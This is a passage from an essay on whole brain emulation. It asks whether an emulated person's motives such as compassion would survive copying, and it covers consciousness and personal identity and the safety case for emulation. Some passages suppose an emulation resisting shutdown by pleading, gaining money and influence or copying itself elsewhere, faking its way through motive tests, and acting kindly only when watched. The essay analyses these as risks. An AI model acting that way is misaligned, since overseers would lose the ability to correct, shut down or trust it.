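Compassion also depends on the learning part. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* compared 25 people with damage to that region, low in the front of the brain, with 15 people who had damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. They chose between resting and making a physical effort to earn rewards, either for themselves or for someone else. People with damage to the region put in less effort than the others when someone else would benefit, although damage towards its sides had the opposite effect. This fits Byrnes's account, since such damage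 could break the learned links, but it means that a perfect copy of the steering part would not be enough to preserve compassion.

### What an emulation could leave out

Care for a companion in pain is an example of a motive with its own circuit. In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) injected a painful component of bee venom into a mouse's neck and returned it to a cagemate, which groomed it and licked the wound for about 15 minutes. When they destroyed the neurons in the cagemate's hypothalamus that make the hormone vasopressin, the cagemate gave less care. Mice born without one type of vasopressin receptor also gave less care, yet did as well as other mice on general tests of sociability, anxiety and pain. An emulation with a similar fault could pass a broad temperament check and still lack this motive.

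Modellers would have to know which chemical to get right, and the obvious guess may be wrong. Mice that could not make oxytocin, often called the bonding hormone, cared for their cagemates as usual.

It is doubtful that the mice felt anything like compassion. When Geng and colleagues switched on the neurons that respond to vasopressin, mice made licking movements even when alone, so the circuit partly controls the action itself. *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* raises a similar doubt about another experiment, because a chemical that only makes a mouse approach and investigate could produce contact that looks like help.

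Human circuits may also differ from those of mice. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* sorted 433,369 cells into 452 types. *From identity to function* reports that a third of the groups of neurons were specific to humans in the three regions where researchers could best compare the species. In a discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes estimates that the steering part contains a few thousand distinctive groups of neurons and that laboratories carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years, which is why Byrnes wants faster methods.

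Hormones that travel in the blood do not appear on a wiring map. In 1999 Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues treated a nine-year-old girl who could not make leptin, a hormone from fat tissue that reduces appetite. She had been constantly hungry, and daily injections of leptin brought her eating under control. An emulation without leptin might be just as hungry. Builders might want to leave out stress hormones as a kindness, but this could also make the emulation care less about others. When Geng and colleagues gave mice a drug that blocks a stress-hormone receptor, the mice cared less for companions in pain.

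Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that alter how large numbers of neurons respond. Mice that cannot make dopamine eat too little and die at about three weeks old, but raising the dopamine in their striatum to a tenth of the normal level restores feeding, as *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* describes. These mice still prefer sugar water to plain water. *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson’s Disease* cites this as evidence that dopamine is needed for wanting food but not for liking it.

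Dopamine's role in motivation is not quite settled. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* reports that dopamine-deficient mice began eating about as often as normal mice even 72 hours after their last dose of a dopamine-restoring drug, although they ate less. Part of their difficulty may be in making the movements needed to eat. Either way, an emulation with badly modelled dopamine might enjoy things but seldom pursue them.

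Drugs can shift people's moral motives within hours. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), volunteers chose between different amounts of money for themselves and different numbers of mildly painful electric shocks, given either to them or to a stranger. People on a placebo needed about 44p for each extra shock to the stranger. Those given one dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin, needed 73p. Levodopa, which raises dopamine, had a weaker effect, reducing people's usual tendency to spare the stranger more than themselves. An emulation whose serotonin was slightly wrong might therefore be noticeably more or less willing to hurt someone, even if its knowledge of right and wrong was intact.

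The brain also depends on signals from the rest of the body. *Metabolic sensing in AgRP neurons integrates homeostatic state with dopamine signalling* reports that when researchers impaired the ability of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus to sense the body's energy supply, mice released less dopamine while working for sugar pellets. Social motives need bodily signals too. The mice in Dulac's experiments had to touch other mice to satisfy their need for company, so an emulation that could see and hear people but never feel their touch might stay lonely.

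### Does wanting need a body that can die?

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio makes a stronger claim about the body, which is that feelings evolved to show an animal how well it is keeping its temperature, blood sugar and much else within the narrow limits it needs to stay alive. He argues that things matter to an animal ultimately because they help or threaten its survival. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials, so that the robots would have to look after themselves and might acquire something like feelings to motivate them. If Man and Damasio are right, a brain running on a server might have Ruth's knowledge but little reason to use it, because it would have nothing to keep alive. Alan Jasanoff of MIT's McGovern Institute raises a related worry when he asks what would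 give an uploaded mind a sense of purpose.

People with severe spinal injuries are a partial counterexample to this view. They may feel very little of their bodies and still love their children and want to live, but their brains continue to receive hormones through the blood and signals from the heart and gut through nerves that bypass the spinal cord. Nobody has observed a person whose brain had no body at all.

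Builders could give the emulation a simulated body. If the simulated stomach is empty and the simulated leptin is low, an accurate copy of Ruth's hypothalamus should respond as the original did, and she should look for food. That would answer Damasio's argument if the brain needs only the body's signals. It would not answer a version of the argument that requires real danger to the body, but it is hard to see how a neuron could detect the difference. A more practical problem is that someone would have to choose the simulated body's settings. A company might keep the body permanently fed, rested and free of pain. Because hunger and stress act on the same dopamine and care circuits as other motives, Ruth could lose some of those motives along with her appetite.

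### Learning over milliseconds, hours and weeks

Even a copy that starts with all of Ruth's motives has to keep them, and this depends on plasticity. Four processes operate at different speeds, according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*:

| Process | Timescale |
|---|---|
| Neurons respond to their inputs | Milliseconds |
| Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds |
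| Synapses change strength for longer | Minutes to hours |
| Synapses form and disappear | Days to weeks |

Scientists understand the fast processes much better than the slow ones. To learn the rules for slow changes, they would need to watch individual synapses in an intact brain for days. But the methods that show synapses clearly enough across a whole brain destroy the tissue.

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes describes a process that short experiments miss. Animals avoid a new food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it. Neurons in the insula, a part of the cortex, seem to make this possible. Two chemical changes begin in these neurons 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One lasts about three hours and the other about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the past few seconds would find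 these cells baffling.

A frozen emulation avoids the problem because its connections never change. Ruth's love for her son would stay in its synapses indefinitely, but the emulation could act on that love only briefly. If someone told it that he was in hospital, it might be alarmed and plan to visit, but it would have no record of the news once its attention moved elsewhere. The memo estimates that a frozen emulation's behaviour would stay plausible for seconds or minutes.

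After an operation in 1953, the amnesic patient Henry Molaison formed almost no new conscious memories, yet he kept a recognisable personality for decades. But other parts of his brain could still learn, and he got better at new physical skills. Real neurons also keep adjusting their own sensitivity, which stops activity from dying out or running out of control. A completely frozen emulation would have neither ability, so his case doesn't show that one could keep a stable personality. Its operators could restart it every few minutes from the same saved state. Each run would begin with Ruth's motives intact but would be too short for a task like raising a child.

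### Slightly wrong learning rules

If builders do include plasticity, they may get its rules slightly wrong. The memo predicts that the result would be recognisable and coherent but have altered learning, emotions and personality, like a person who had taken a drug for a long time. Its reason is that the brain's fast processes seem robust, since people can lose a good deal of brain tissue and still think and speak, while long-term learning is sensitive to small chemical changes. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory, lack of sleep disrupts its storage, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think.

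Medicines that imitate dopamine can substantially change a person's motives. Some people who take them for Parkinson's disease start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. A French study found that 46% of patients on the drugs developed such a problem within five years, according to the German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*. In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) counted cases at a single point in time and found a lower rate of 15.4% among patients on the drugs, compared with 6.9% among the others. They then followed 156 patients for two years, and the problems became more common among those taking the drugs.

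The disease itself might explain some of this, but people who take the same drugs for prolactinoma, a benign tumour of the pituitary gland, also develop impulse-control problems. *Treatment of Prolactinoma* puts the rate at 8% to 25%.

These cases make the memo's prediction plausible but don't quite establish it. The drugs affect moment-to-moment dopamine signals as well as learning, so they are an imperfect model of a wrong learning rule. Many patients also never develop a problem. An emulation might do better than the patients, because engineers could correct the rule once they knew what was wrong. They might not have to repeat all of that work for each person, because according to the memo, people probably differ mostly in their wiring and share nearly the same rules. But an emulation might also do worse, because a drug acts on a few systems in a brain that can partly compensate, while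 a flawed model could have errors everywhere and enter states that no living brain can reach.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Builders who cannot measure a mechanism could train a neural network to stand in for it, adjusting the network until the whole emulation behaves correctly. Benson-Tilsen argues that the result would be much like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge. Many learning methods work and only a few match the human one, so training is far more likely to find some other working method than the one Ruth's brain used. Developers can also measure whether a system is useful more easily than whether it works internally like a human. Each gap they filled this way would make the emulation more capable without making it much more like her, and the non-human learning method would shape everything it learned afterwards.

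A commenter on Byrnes's *8 examples* defends the opposite strategy, arguing that a system's inputs and outputs indirectly encode the structure that produced them, so a flexible enough network can recover that structure from enough data. Researchers could fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, record everything a mouse does, and train a network to control a virtual mouse in the same way, without needing to know about receptors or hormones.

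This might work for fast behaviour, but Benson-Tilsen has the stronger argument about motives. This is the diary problem again, extended over time. Minute-long recordings rule out networks that go wrong within a minute, but they provide almost no evidence about how a network will change over a year. Longer recordings would help, and researchers could collect them from mice. With humans, researchers would have to rely mostly on outward behaviour, which often fits more than one motive.

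Byrnes prefers to find out what each part of the brain is for. Some hypothalamic neurons release oxytocin in synchronised pulses when a baby suckles, even though no synapses or electrical junctions connect them, and physiologists needed decades to reproduce the pulses from the properties of single cells. A modeller who knows that the cells' function is to release a pulse every few minutes could write that into the model directly. If builders took this approach to compassion, they would at least know what they were approximating, but nobody yet understands in enough detail how human compassion works.

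### An emulated doctor after a minute, a week and a year

Maya is a hypothetical doctor whose emulation has accurate wiring but one serious mistake. A patient's distress made the living Maya tense, and comforting the patient relieved the tension and felt rewarding. In Geng and colleagues' mice, giving care likewise went with lower stress hormones in the carer and activated a dopamine reward pathway. Maya's builders based this system on mouse data, and in her emulation, comforting a patient produces no reward.

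Set the value she places on comforting a patient, *V*, at 1 on the day of the scan. Suppose that she sees 20 patients a day, five days a week, and that each encounter moves *V* a thousandth of the way towards the reward she gets, so α = 0.001. With *r* = 0, after *n* patients

V = (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

These numbers are invented, but they show how an error could stay hidden.

**After a minute**, she has met one frightened patient and *V* is 0.999. She still has all the habits and predictions she learned in life, so she speaks gently and stays until he is calm, and nobody could tell her from the original.

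**After a week**, she has seen 100 patients and *V* is 0.90. She ends a few conversations sooner than she used to, but her colleagues notice nothing. If she feels a little flat, she may attribute it to the strangeness of having been uploaded.

**After a year** and 5,000 patients, *V* is below 0.01. Maya still knows exactly what a kind doctor would say, just as the high-functioning sociopaths Byrnes describes can answer questions about ethics without being moved by it. She may keep saying it because she wants her colleagues' respect. But comforting people is now an instrumental goal for her instead of a final one, so she might stop when nobody is watching.

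With a milder error, such as a reward that arrived at 70% of its proper strength, *V* would settle at 0.7, and Maya might seem no worse than a tired doctor. The formula also leaves out the fact that people keep promises after the feeling behind them has faded. If Maya noticed the change while she still cared, she might ask the engineers to repair it. A frozen Maya would never lose her compassion, but she would forget each patient within minutes.

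### Testing whether motives have survived

A good test would make the emulation give something up. The price-per-shock task is a useful model because it yields a number. Leaving out a correction for people's greater sensitivity to losses, Crockett and colleagues describe each choice as

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Δ*V* is how much better the more painful option seems, Δ*m* is the extra money, Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks, and κ measures aversion to causing harm. The chooser is indifferent when Δ*V* is zero, which happens when the extra money is κ/(1 − κ) per extra shock. Researchers could estimate κ for Ruth before the scan and for her emulation afterwards. Money might mean little to an emulation, so they could offer it extra running time instead. They could also use the effort task given to people with brain damage to compare Ruth with her emulation.

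Testers could also interfere with the model, as Philip Shiu's team did with the fly model. If blocking the vasopressin receptor makes living mice less caring, blocking it in an emulated mouse should do the same. A model that produced the right behavior through the wrong mechanism would probably fail some of these tests.

Slow divergence is harder to detect. Suppose that a person's score on a test of compassion typically varies by 10% between sittings. Maya's score falls by about 10% over her first week, so a single retest could not distinguish the decline from ordinary variation. Testers could run 25 copies of her for the same week and average their scores, which would cut the random variation to about 2% and make the decline obvious. If each copy ran for 40 hours that week, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, the experiment would cost $20 million to $80 million.

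Averaging reveals only changes that have already begun. Compulsive gambling can appear years after a patient starts a dopamine drug, and one-week trials would miss those cases no matter how many were run. Testers also need long trials, preferably with animals first. An emulated mouse running at five times natural speed would live through a year in about ten weeks, and researchers could compare a group of these emulations with living mice of the same strain.

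The comparison is harder for a human being, because the scan destroys the brain. People change over a year anyway, and the living Maya might have burned out too. Testers could compare her emulation with other doctors, but they could never find out how she would have turned out. An emulation might also work out what the tests were for, as any clever agent could, and its memories of what the original cared about would make the right answers easy to fake.

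## Would an emulation really want anything, and would it be the same person?

Suppose an emulation of Ruth passed all those tests. It gives up running time to spare strangers pain, as Ruth would have, and asks after her son each morning. Philosophers could still doubt whether it wants or feels anything and, if it does, whether it is Ruth. The first doubt matters much more for how people should treat the emulation than for whether it is dangerous. The second affects behaviour directly, because many of Ruth's motives are about herself, and a computer can run several copies of her.

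### The argument from gradual replacement

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, meaning what causes it and what it causes. On this view, Ruth's fear for her son is the state that starts when she hears screeching brakes, makes her run towards the road, and subsides when she sees him on the pavement. If a state in a computer has all the same causes and effects, a functionalist counts it as fear for her son, whatever the hardware. Computational functionalism adds that running the right program is enough to produce such states. Most people who expect an emulation to have a mind rely on computational functionalism.

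Some people accept this for planning or memory but not for consciousness. A creature is conscious, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is "something it is like" to be that creature. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that a good enough copy would be conscious too:

1. Assume that a chip can exactly reproduce how any part of the brain responds to its inputs.
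2. Swap one of Ruth's neurons for such a chip. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so Ruth says and does exactly what she would have said and done anyway.
3. Repeat this until no neurons remain. Ruth behaves as she always did, and still says she is conscious.
4. Her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed throughout.
5. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron made the difference between a full conscious life and none. Surgeons could replace that neuron in smaller pieces, and then a fragment of a neuron would have to make the difference, which is very hard to believe.
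6. If it faded, then at some point Ruth was, say, seeing in black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours looked normal. She was conscious and reasoning as well as ever, yet badly wrong about her own experience.
7. The likeliest answer is therefore that it stayed.

Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. He thinks simulating consciousness produces the real thing, as simulating a computer does, although simulating a rainstorm makes nothing wet. Nobody can explain how silicon could produce experience, but the same is true of neurons.

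### Why an emulation might feel nothing

John Searle argued in 1980 that no program could be enough to produce a mind. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The answers are perfect, but the man understands none of them. Some replied that a program copying a real brain would be different, so Searle imagined the man operating a network of water pipes with a valve for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man produces the right answers by working the valves, but Searle thought that nothing in this system understands Chinese either. He held that brains cause understanding through their biology, much as stomachs cause digestion, and that a computer model of a stomach doesn't digest anything. He allowed that some other material might have the same powers as a brain, but not that a program could supply them.

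The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole procedure and still not understand a word. His example relies on our confidence that pipes couldn't understand anything, and that confidence may be unreliable for a system so far outside our experience. At one valve a second, the man would need about five million years to turn one valve for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses.

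Searle later described what fading might be like for a patient whose surgeons are replacing her brain with silicon. She feels herself going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly report seeing a red object. She would not be making the strange mistake in step 6, because she knows what is happening to her. But it is hard to see where in her brain her horror would occur, since the chips do exactly what the neurons did and nothing in their activity corresponds to the new thought.

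The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to hardware. According to the theory, a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts constrain one another's past and future states as a single whole. The program a machine runs is therefore irrelevant, and a network whose signals only flow forwards has no consciousness. On this view, an emulation on ordinary processors would probably have very little consciousness, however well it talked, because their circuits are so unlike a brain's. The same emulation might be fully conscious on neuromorphic hardware with a physical unit for each neuron and a physical link for each synapse. So Ruth might stay conscious with chips in her skull but lose consciousness when someone moved the program to a server. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving people for possible revival, describes a similar disagreement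 about whether an emulation would need the brain's own causal interactions.

Functionalists find this odd. Both machines would say yes if asked whether they were conscious, and the same computation would produce both answers, so consciousness would have no influence on what either machine said about it. The theory also implies that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing interesting, would be more conscious than a person. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed this out in 2014, and Tononi accepted it.

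The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He rejects the first step of the replacement argument because what brains do may be inseparable from what they are. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes straight through cell membranes, so a replacement chip would have to detect it at an impractical number of points. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron from a build-up of harmful chemicals. If no chip can do exactly what a neuron does, Ruth's behaviour would change as the chips went in, and her experience might well change too. Seth also cites the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove, since anyone who thinks that neurons matter will expect Ruth's experience to change, perhaps without her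 noticing.

Seth's positive case, like Antonio Damasio's, starts from the body's need to stay alive. On this account, emotions are the brain's best guesses about the state of the body, and they help to regulate it. Each cell also works to stay alive by constantly rebuilding itself, which no ordinary computer does. Seth doesn't require a system to be carbon-based, so an artificial one might qualify if it were in some real sense alive.

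Chalmers can answer that the first step already covers everything in the brain that matters, including nitric oxide. Seth thinks we can't learn much by imagining a perfect duplicate if nobody could ever build one. But an emulation wouldn't have to be perfect to act like Ruth, since by Sandberg and Bostrom's standard its errors only have to stay below the brain's own noise. Others question whether only living things can be conscious. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Seth concedes that his case may be wrong altogether.

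The replacement argument works well against the view that experience could fade while everything in the brain kept working as before. It is weaker against Seth, who doubts that everything would. Experiments could partly settle that doubt by checking whether models that leave out metabolism still predict what neurons do. It would be harder to test whether a model that predicted neurons perfectly would feel anything, because Ruth believed she was conscious, and an accurate emulation of her would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

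### Wanting without feeling

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with them reliably predicts what it does. By that standard, an emulation that reliably protects Ruth's son wants him to be safe, and there is no further fact about whether it really does. Searle distinguished real desires from those people attribute only as a way of talking, as when a gardener says that the lawn is thirsty. For Searle, the emulation would have no more real desires than the lawn, though its behaviour would be far more complicated.

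Suppose that the emulation has no experience, and that the company running it plans to shut it down. The patterns of activity that went with Ruth's fear of death start up in the model. They combine with what the model has stored about the company, and it begins to search for options, as Ruth would have. It might plead with the engineers, hire a lawyer, earn money to rent its own servers or copy itself to another machine. Money and influential friends would help with nearly all of these, so it would have reason to gain both. Dennett and Searle could agree about every message it sent, but Dennett would say that it wanted to survive and was seeking power to do so, while Searle would say that it was only behaving as if it had these goals.

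Stuart Russell's coffee robot likewise had reason to disable the human whether or not it felt anything. An emulation with no conscious experience could behave as ambitiously, fearfully or ruthlessly as the person it came from.

Seth's view affects the risk in one way. If some of the brain's work can't run on a computer, the emulation might not act like Ruth and could lack her motives. But this would be a copying error, like leaving out a hormone or using the wrong learning rule, and it would eventually show in the emulation's behaviour. The system could also still do harm. Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, so a good enough simulation of intelligence may be real intelligence.

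Moral status, however, probably does depend on experience. Testers might run 25 copies of the doctor Maya for a week and then delete them. If functionalism is right, they may have killed 25 people, whereas they only deleted some files if Searle is right.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, imagine a machine that begs not to be switched off when a premature baby's incubator needs the only plug. They would unplug the machine. As idealists, they think experience is fundamental to reality, and they hold that only a living body can belong to a conscious subject. Even if they are right that the machine feels nothing, its owners should take the begging as a warning, because a machine that acts as if it wants to stay on may take other steps to avoid being switched off.

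People's beliefs about consciousness could also affect the risk, whether or not they are true. Seth expects that some AI systems will seem conscious even to people who firmly believe they aren't, and that people will more readily follow advice from a system they think cares about them. An emulation with Ruth's voice and memories would probably have this effect on her friends, and her son might refuse to let anyone switch it off.

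### Would it be Ruth?

"The same person" can mean someone exactly alike or the very same individual. Identical twins may be exactly alike, but they are two people, and one can die while the other lives. An emulation could likewise be exactly like Ruth without being her. This matters most if the scan destroys her brain, as current methods would. She survives the operation only if the emulation is her; otherwise the technicians have killed her and made a replacement.

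Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On biological theories, Ruth survives as long as her brain or body does, so the scan kills her. On psychological theories, she survives as long as her memories, intentions and character continue in the right way, so she may survive the scan. On closest-continuer theories, she is whichever later being most closely continues her. That would be the emulation if the scan destroyed her brain, but not if it left her brain intact.

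Chalmers gives an argument for each side. In the pessimists' argument, a future scanner reads Ruth's brain without harming it. She goes home to her son, while an emulation of her wakes in the computer. We would naturally say that the woman who went home is Ruth and that the emulation is a copy. Destroying her brain would change nothing in the computer, so it is hard to see how it could turn the copy into Ruth.

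Optimists can appeal to a case in which surgeons replace 1% of Ruth's brain every month for 100 months. Replacing 1% in any one month surely doesn't end her life, so she is still there after the last operation. The surgeons could then do the same thing over hours, minutes or seconds. If speed makes no difference, she also survives when they replace everything at once, as in a destructive upload.

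The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers leans towards the optimists. He would happily choose a gradual scan but would hesitate before a destructive one.

Other philosophers doubt that uploading someone gradually helps preserve their identity. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider point out that people, like other objects, move along continuous paths, whereas an uploaded person would jump from a skull to a computer without passing through the space between. They think gradual uploading has the same problem, and they are pessimistic about both methods. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, also see no reason to prefer the gradual method, but they support uploading and regard scan-and-copy as no worse.

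*Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends the distinction between gradual replacement and scan-and-copy by appealing to immanent causation, in which each stage of a thing directly brings about the next. Ruth's working brain carries her from one month to the next during gradual replacement, whereas a data file and a team of technicians come between her brain and the upload in a scan-and-copy. The philosopher Huaping Wang combines the doubts about identity and consciousness, arguing that if the upload isn't conscious, there is no point in its continuing, and if it is, the consciousness belongs to the upload and not to the person who hoped to survive.

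Derek Parfit thought that people worry too much about identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons moving the two halves of a person's brain into two new bodies, producing two people who each wake with the original person's memories and character. They can't both be the original, because they are two different people, and choosing one would be arbitrary. But if only one had woken, most people would say that the original had survived, and the other one waking too can hardly mean that the original died. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity is what matters, and a person can have it with two successors at once.

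In another of Parfit's examples, a man who will soon die talks to his replica on Mars. The replica loves the man's wife, will help to bring up his children and will finish his book. Parfit thought this was about as good as surviving. The example is comforting partly because the man is about to die, since if he recovered, he and the replica would both want to go home to the same wife.

### Two Ruths and one son

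Suppose the scan destroys Ruth's brain and the company accidentally starts two emulations of her, A and B. They have exactly the same values, but some of those values refer to "me". When either thinks "my son must be safe", she means the same boy, so whatever makes him safe satisfies both. But when either thinks "I must be the one who brings him up", she means herself, not the other emulation.

To see how this could lead to conflict, give each copy a score for how well things go by her own lights:

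score = 20*s* + 6*t* + 8*r*

Here *s* is 1 if the boy is safe and 0 if he isn't, *t* is this copy's share of the time he spends with either of them, and *r* is 1 if this copy keeps running and 0 if she doesn't. The weights are invented.

| Outcome | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| He is safe, and both run and share his time equally | 31 | 31 |
| He is safe, and only A runs | 34 | 20 |
| He is safe, and only B runs | 20 | 34 |
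| He is in danger, and both run and share his time equally | 11 | 11 |

If he is in danger, they cooperate perfectly. Either would let the company switch her off to save him, because her score would rise from 11 to 20. Once he is safe, they have reason to fight over his time, since he can't spend the same hour with both. If the company can afford to run only one of them, each would score 14 points more if it ran her instead of the other. Even if it can run both, each would score 3 points more without the other.

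Suppose A considers trying to get B deleted, knowing that she will be deleted if she fails. If her chance of success is *q*, her expected score is 34*q* + 20(1 − *q*), which is above 31 only when *q* is greater than 11/14, or about 79%. Neither copy would try this at even odds, but one who had sole control of their bank account, or a friend among the engineers, might be tempted. The formula leaves out Ruth's conscience, which would probably stop her. Quarrels over birthdays, savings and who signs the school forms seem much more likely than a deletion, and with thousands of copies they could become political.

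This conflict comes from self-regarding motives, which are common in people but which machines need not have. It can arise even if the copying is perfect and the copies' values never drift. Two copies of the coffee robot would have something to fight over if each wanted to be the one that delivered the coffee, but not if each wanted only for the coffee to arrive.

Ruth's opinions about identity might change the result. If she came to care only that some Ruth was running and that her son spent his time with some Ruth, the first three outcomes would all score 34 for both copies, and they would have no reason to compete. Copies of people who agree with Parfit might therefore be more peaceful. But a philosophical argument may not remove an evolved fear of death, so Ruth could agree with all of *Reasons and Persons* and still panic when the engineers chose B.

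If the scan left Ruth unharmed, she and her emulation would both exist. Chalmers remarks that it would be natural to say the biological original has rights to the possessions and friends, and the copy doesn't. The emulation would then love Ruth's son as much as she did, but have no right to see him. Ruth could promise before the scan that any emulation would stay away. The emulation would remember making that promise, and might also remember expecting to be the one who went home.

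### What philosophers, neuroscientists and biostasis practitioners think

Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 1,785 completed it. About 1,000 answered the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). Of these, 54% accepted or leaned towards death and 28% survival, while the rest gave other answers.

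This question doesn't separate the two doubts. Someone might choose "death" because they think computers can't be conscious, or because they think a conscious copy would be a different person. Another question was about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter. The result would be a living human, so the doubt about computers doesn't arise, but 40% chose death and 35% survival. Doubts about identity therefore probably explain much of the pessimism about uploading, and doubts about computers add to it. Searle's Chinese room still persuades many philosophers, since 67% of those who answered said that it doesn't understand Chinese and 18% said that it does.

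Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists whether a preserved brain would hold enough information to make an emulation. They contacted about 4,100 people who had published on the physical basis of memory or presented at a computational neuroscience conference, and received 312 responses, 230 of them complete.

Participants imagined a well-preserved animal brain, along with recordings of brain activity from other members of the species. They estimated the probability that someone could in theory make an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". The median answer was 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded from the same animal while it was alive. Participants disagreed sharply on the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain,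 with a median of 41% but answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

The median participant gave a 50% chance that a human emulation would exist by about 2125, roughly 60 years later than the median in Sandberg's model. The low response rate is a reason for caution. The main questions were about memory, so even a confident answer wouldn't settle whether an emulation of Ruth would care about her son or only remember him.

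In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied. Asked about an optimal whole-brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", 16 at least leaned towards thinking it would be genuine revival with continuity of experience, five at least leaned the other way, and one was unsure.

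People who work on reviving the dead are likely to be optimists, so this result is a poor guide to expert opinion. It may be a better guide to what the first emulated people will believe, because anyone who thinks uploading is death is unlikely to volunteer. Those beliefs could affect how the emulations behave. One of McKenzie and colleagues' respondents observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of someone with philosophical reservations would be unhappy to learn that it was an emulation.

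Even among enthusiasts for mind uploading, some hold that each copy immediately becomes a separate person, so ending it would be a death. Others hold that a person consists mainly of memories, so deleting a spare copy may be acceptable as long as the memories survive elsewhere. An emulation of someone who sincerely held the second view might be less resistant to being switched off.

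## Why might a mind copied from a human be safer than AI built from scratch?

If researchers overcame the problems of copying, they could make an emulation that kept a decent person's motives. Many people who worried early about dangerous AI hoped that something like this would come before any other powerful machine. Anna Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would make the arrival of human-level AI safer. Salamon explained the reasons in a conference talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. MIRI (2014), the AI safety institute where both worked at the time, dates the talk to 2011. The case still rests on much the same five arguments, though language models have weakened some of them.

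### The copy already has values

Anyone who builds an AI from scratch has to give it good motives, which Sandberg (2011) called the "inverse ethics problem" in a mailing-list post, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?* The designer starts with a list of acceptable behaviours, which is never complete, and must find a motivation that would produce all of them without producing something terrible in an unforeseen situation. An organisation then has to want to build that motivation despite competition, and its programmers have to implement it without serious mistakes. A faithful emulation avoids most of this. If the thought of hurting a child horrifies someone, it will horrify their copy too, without anyone having to define harm.

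Eth (2017) adds in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that small copying mistakes may be tolerable, because brains cope with small disturbances. Psychologists and psychiatrists also have some experience recognising antisocial people, while nobody has comparable experience with new kinds of machine.

The Parkinson's patients who began to gamble show that the point about small mistakes is only partly right. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo that predicted similar changes in emulations, warns that uploading might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Screening would catch such a copy, but could easily miss a slow loss of compassion like Maya's.

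Language models have weakened another part of the argument. In 2017 Eth could reasonably ask how anyone would explain fairness or happiness to a machine. Today's models discuss both fluently, so the harder problem is making a system care about fairness and keep caring, which a faithful emulation would still help with.

### Eth's comparison of three kinds of AI

Eth compares emulation with neuromorphic AI and AI built from scratch, starting from Bostrom's discussion in *Superintelligence*.

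| | AI built from scratch | Neuromorphic AI | Whole-brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving it chosen values | Hard | Harder, because the design is messier | Perhaps hardest |
| Human values from the start | No | No | Yes, as far as the person had them |
| Limit on its abilities | Highest | Possibly higher than emulation | The brain's design holds it back |

Eth then sketches expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first, because a more brain-like system is messier and harder to align with any chosen values. It rises steeply at the end, because a very close copy brings human values with it. Neuromorphic AI is near the bottom of the curve, and emulation is above AI built from scratch.

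The curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on data. If it is roughly right, then near its steep end an almost perfect emulation could be much less safe than a perfect one, and perhaps less safe than an AI that never resembled a brain.

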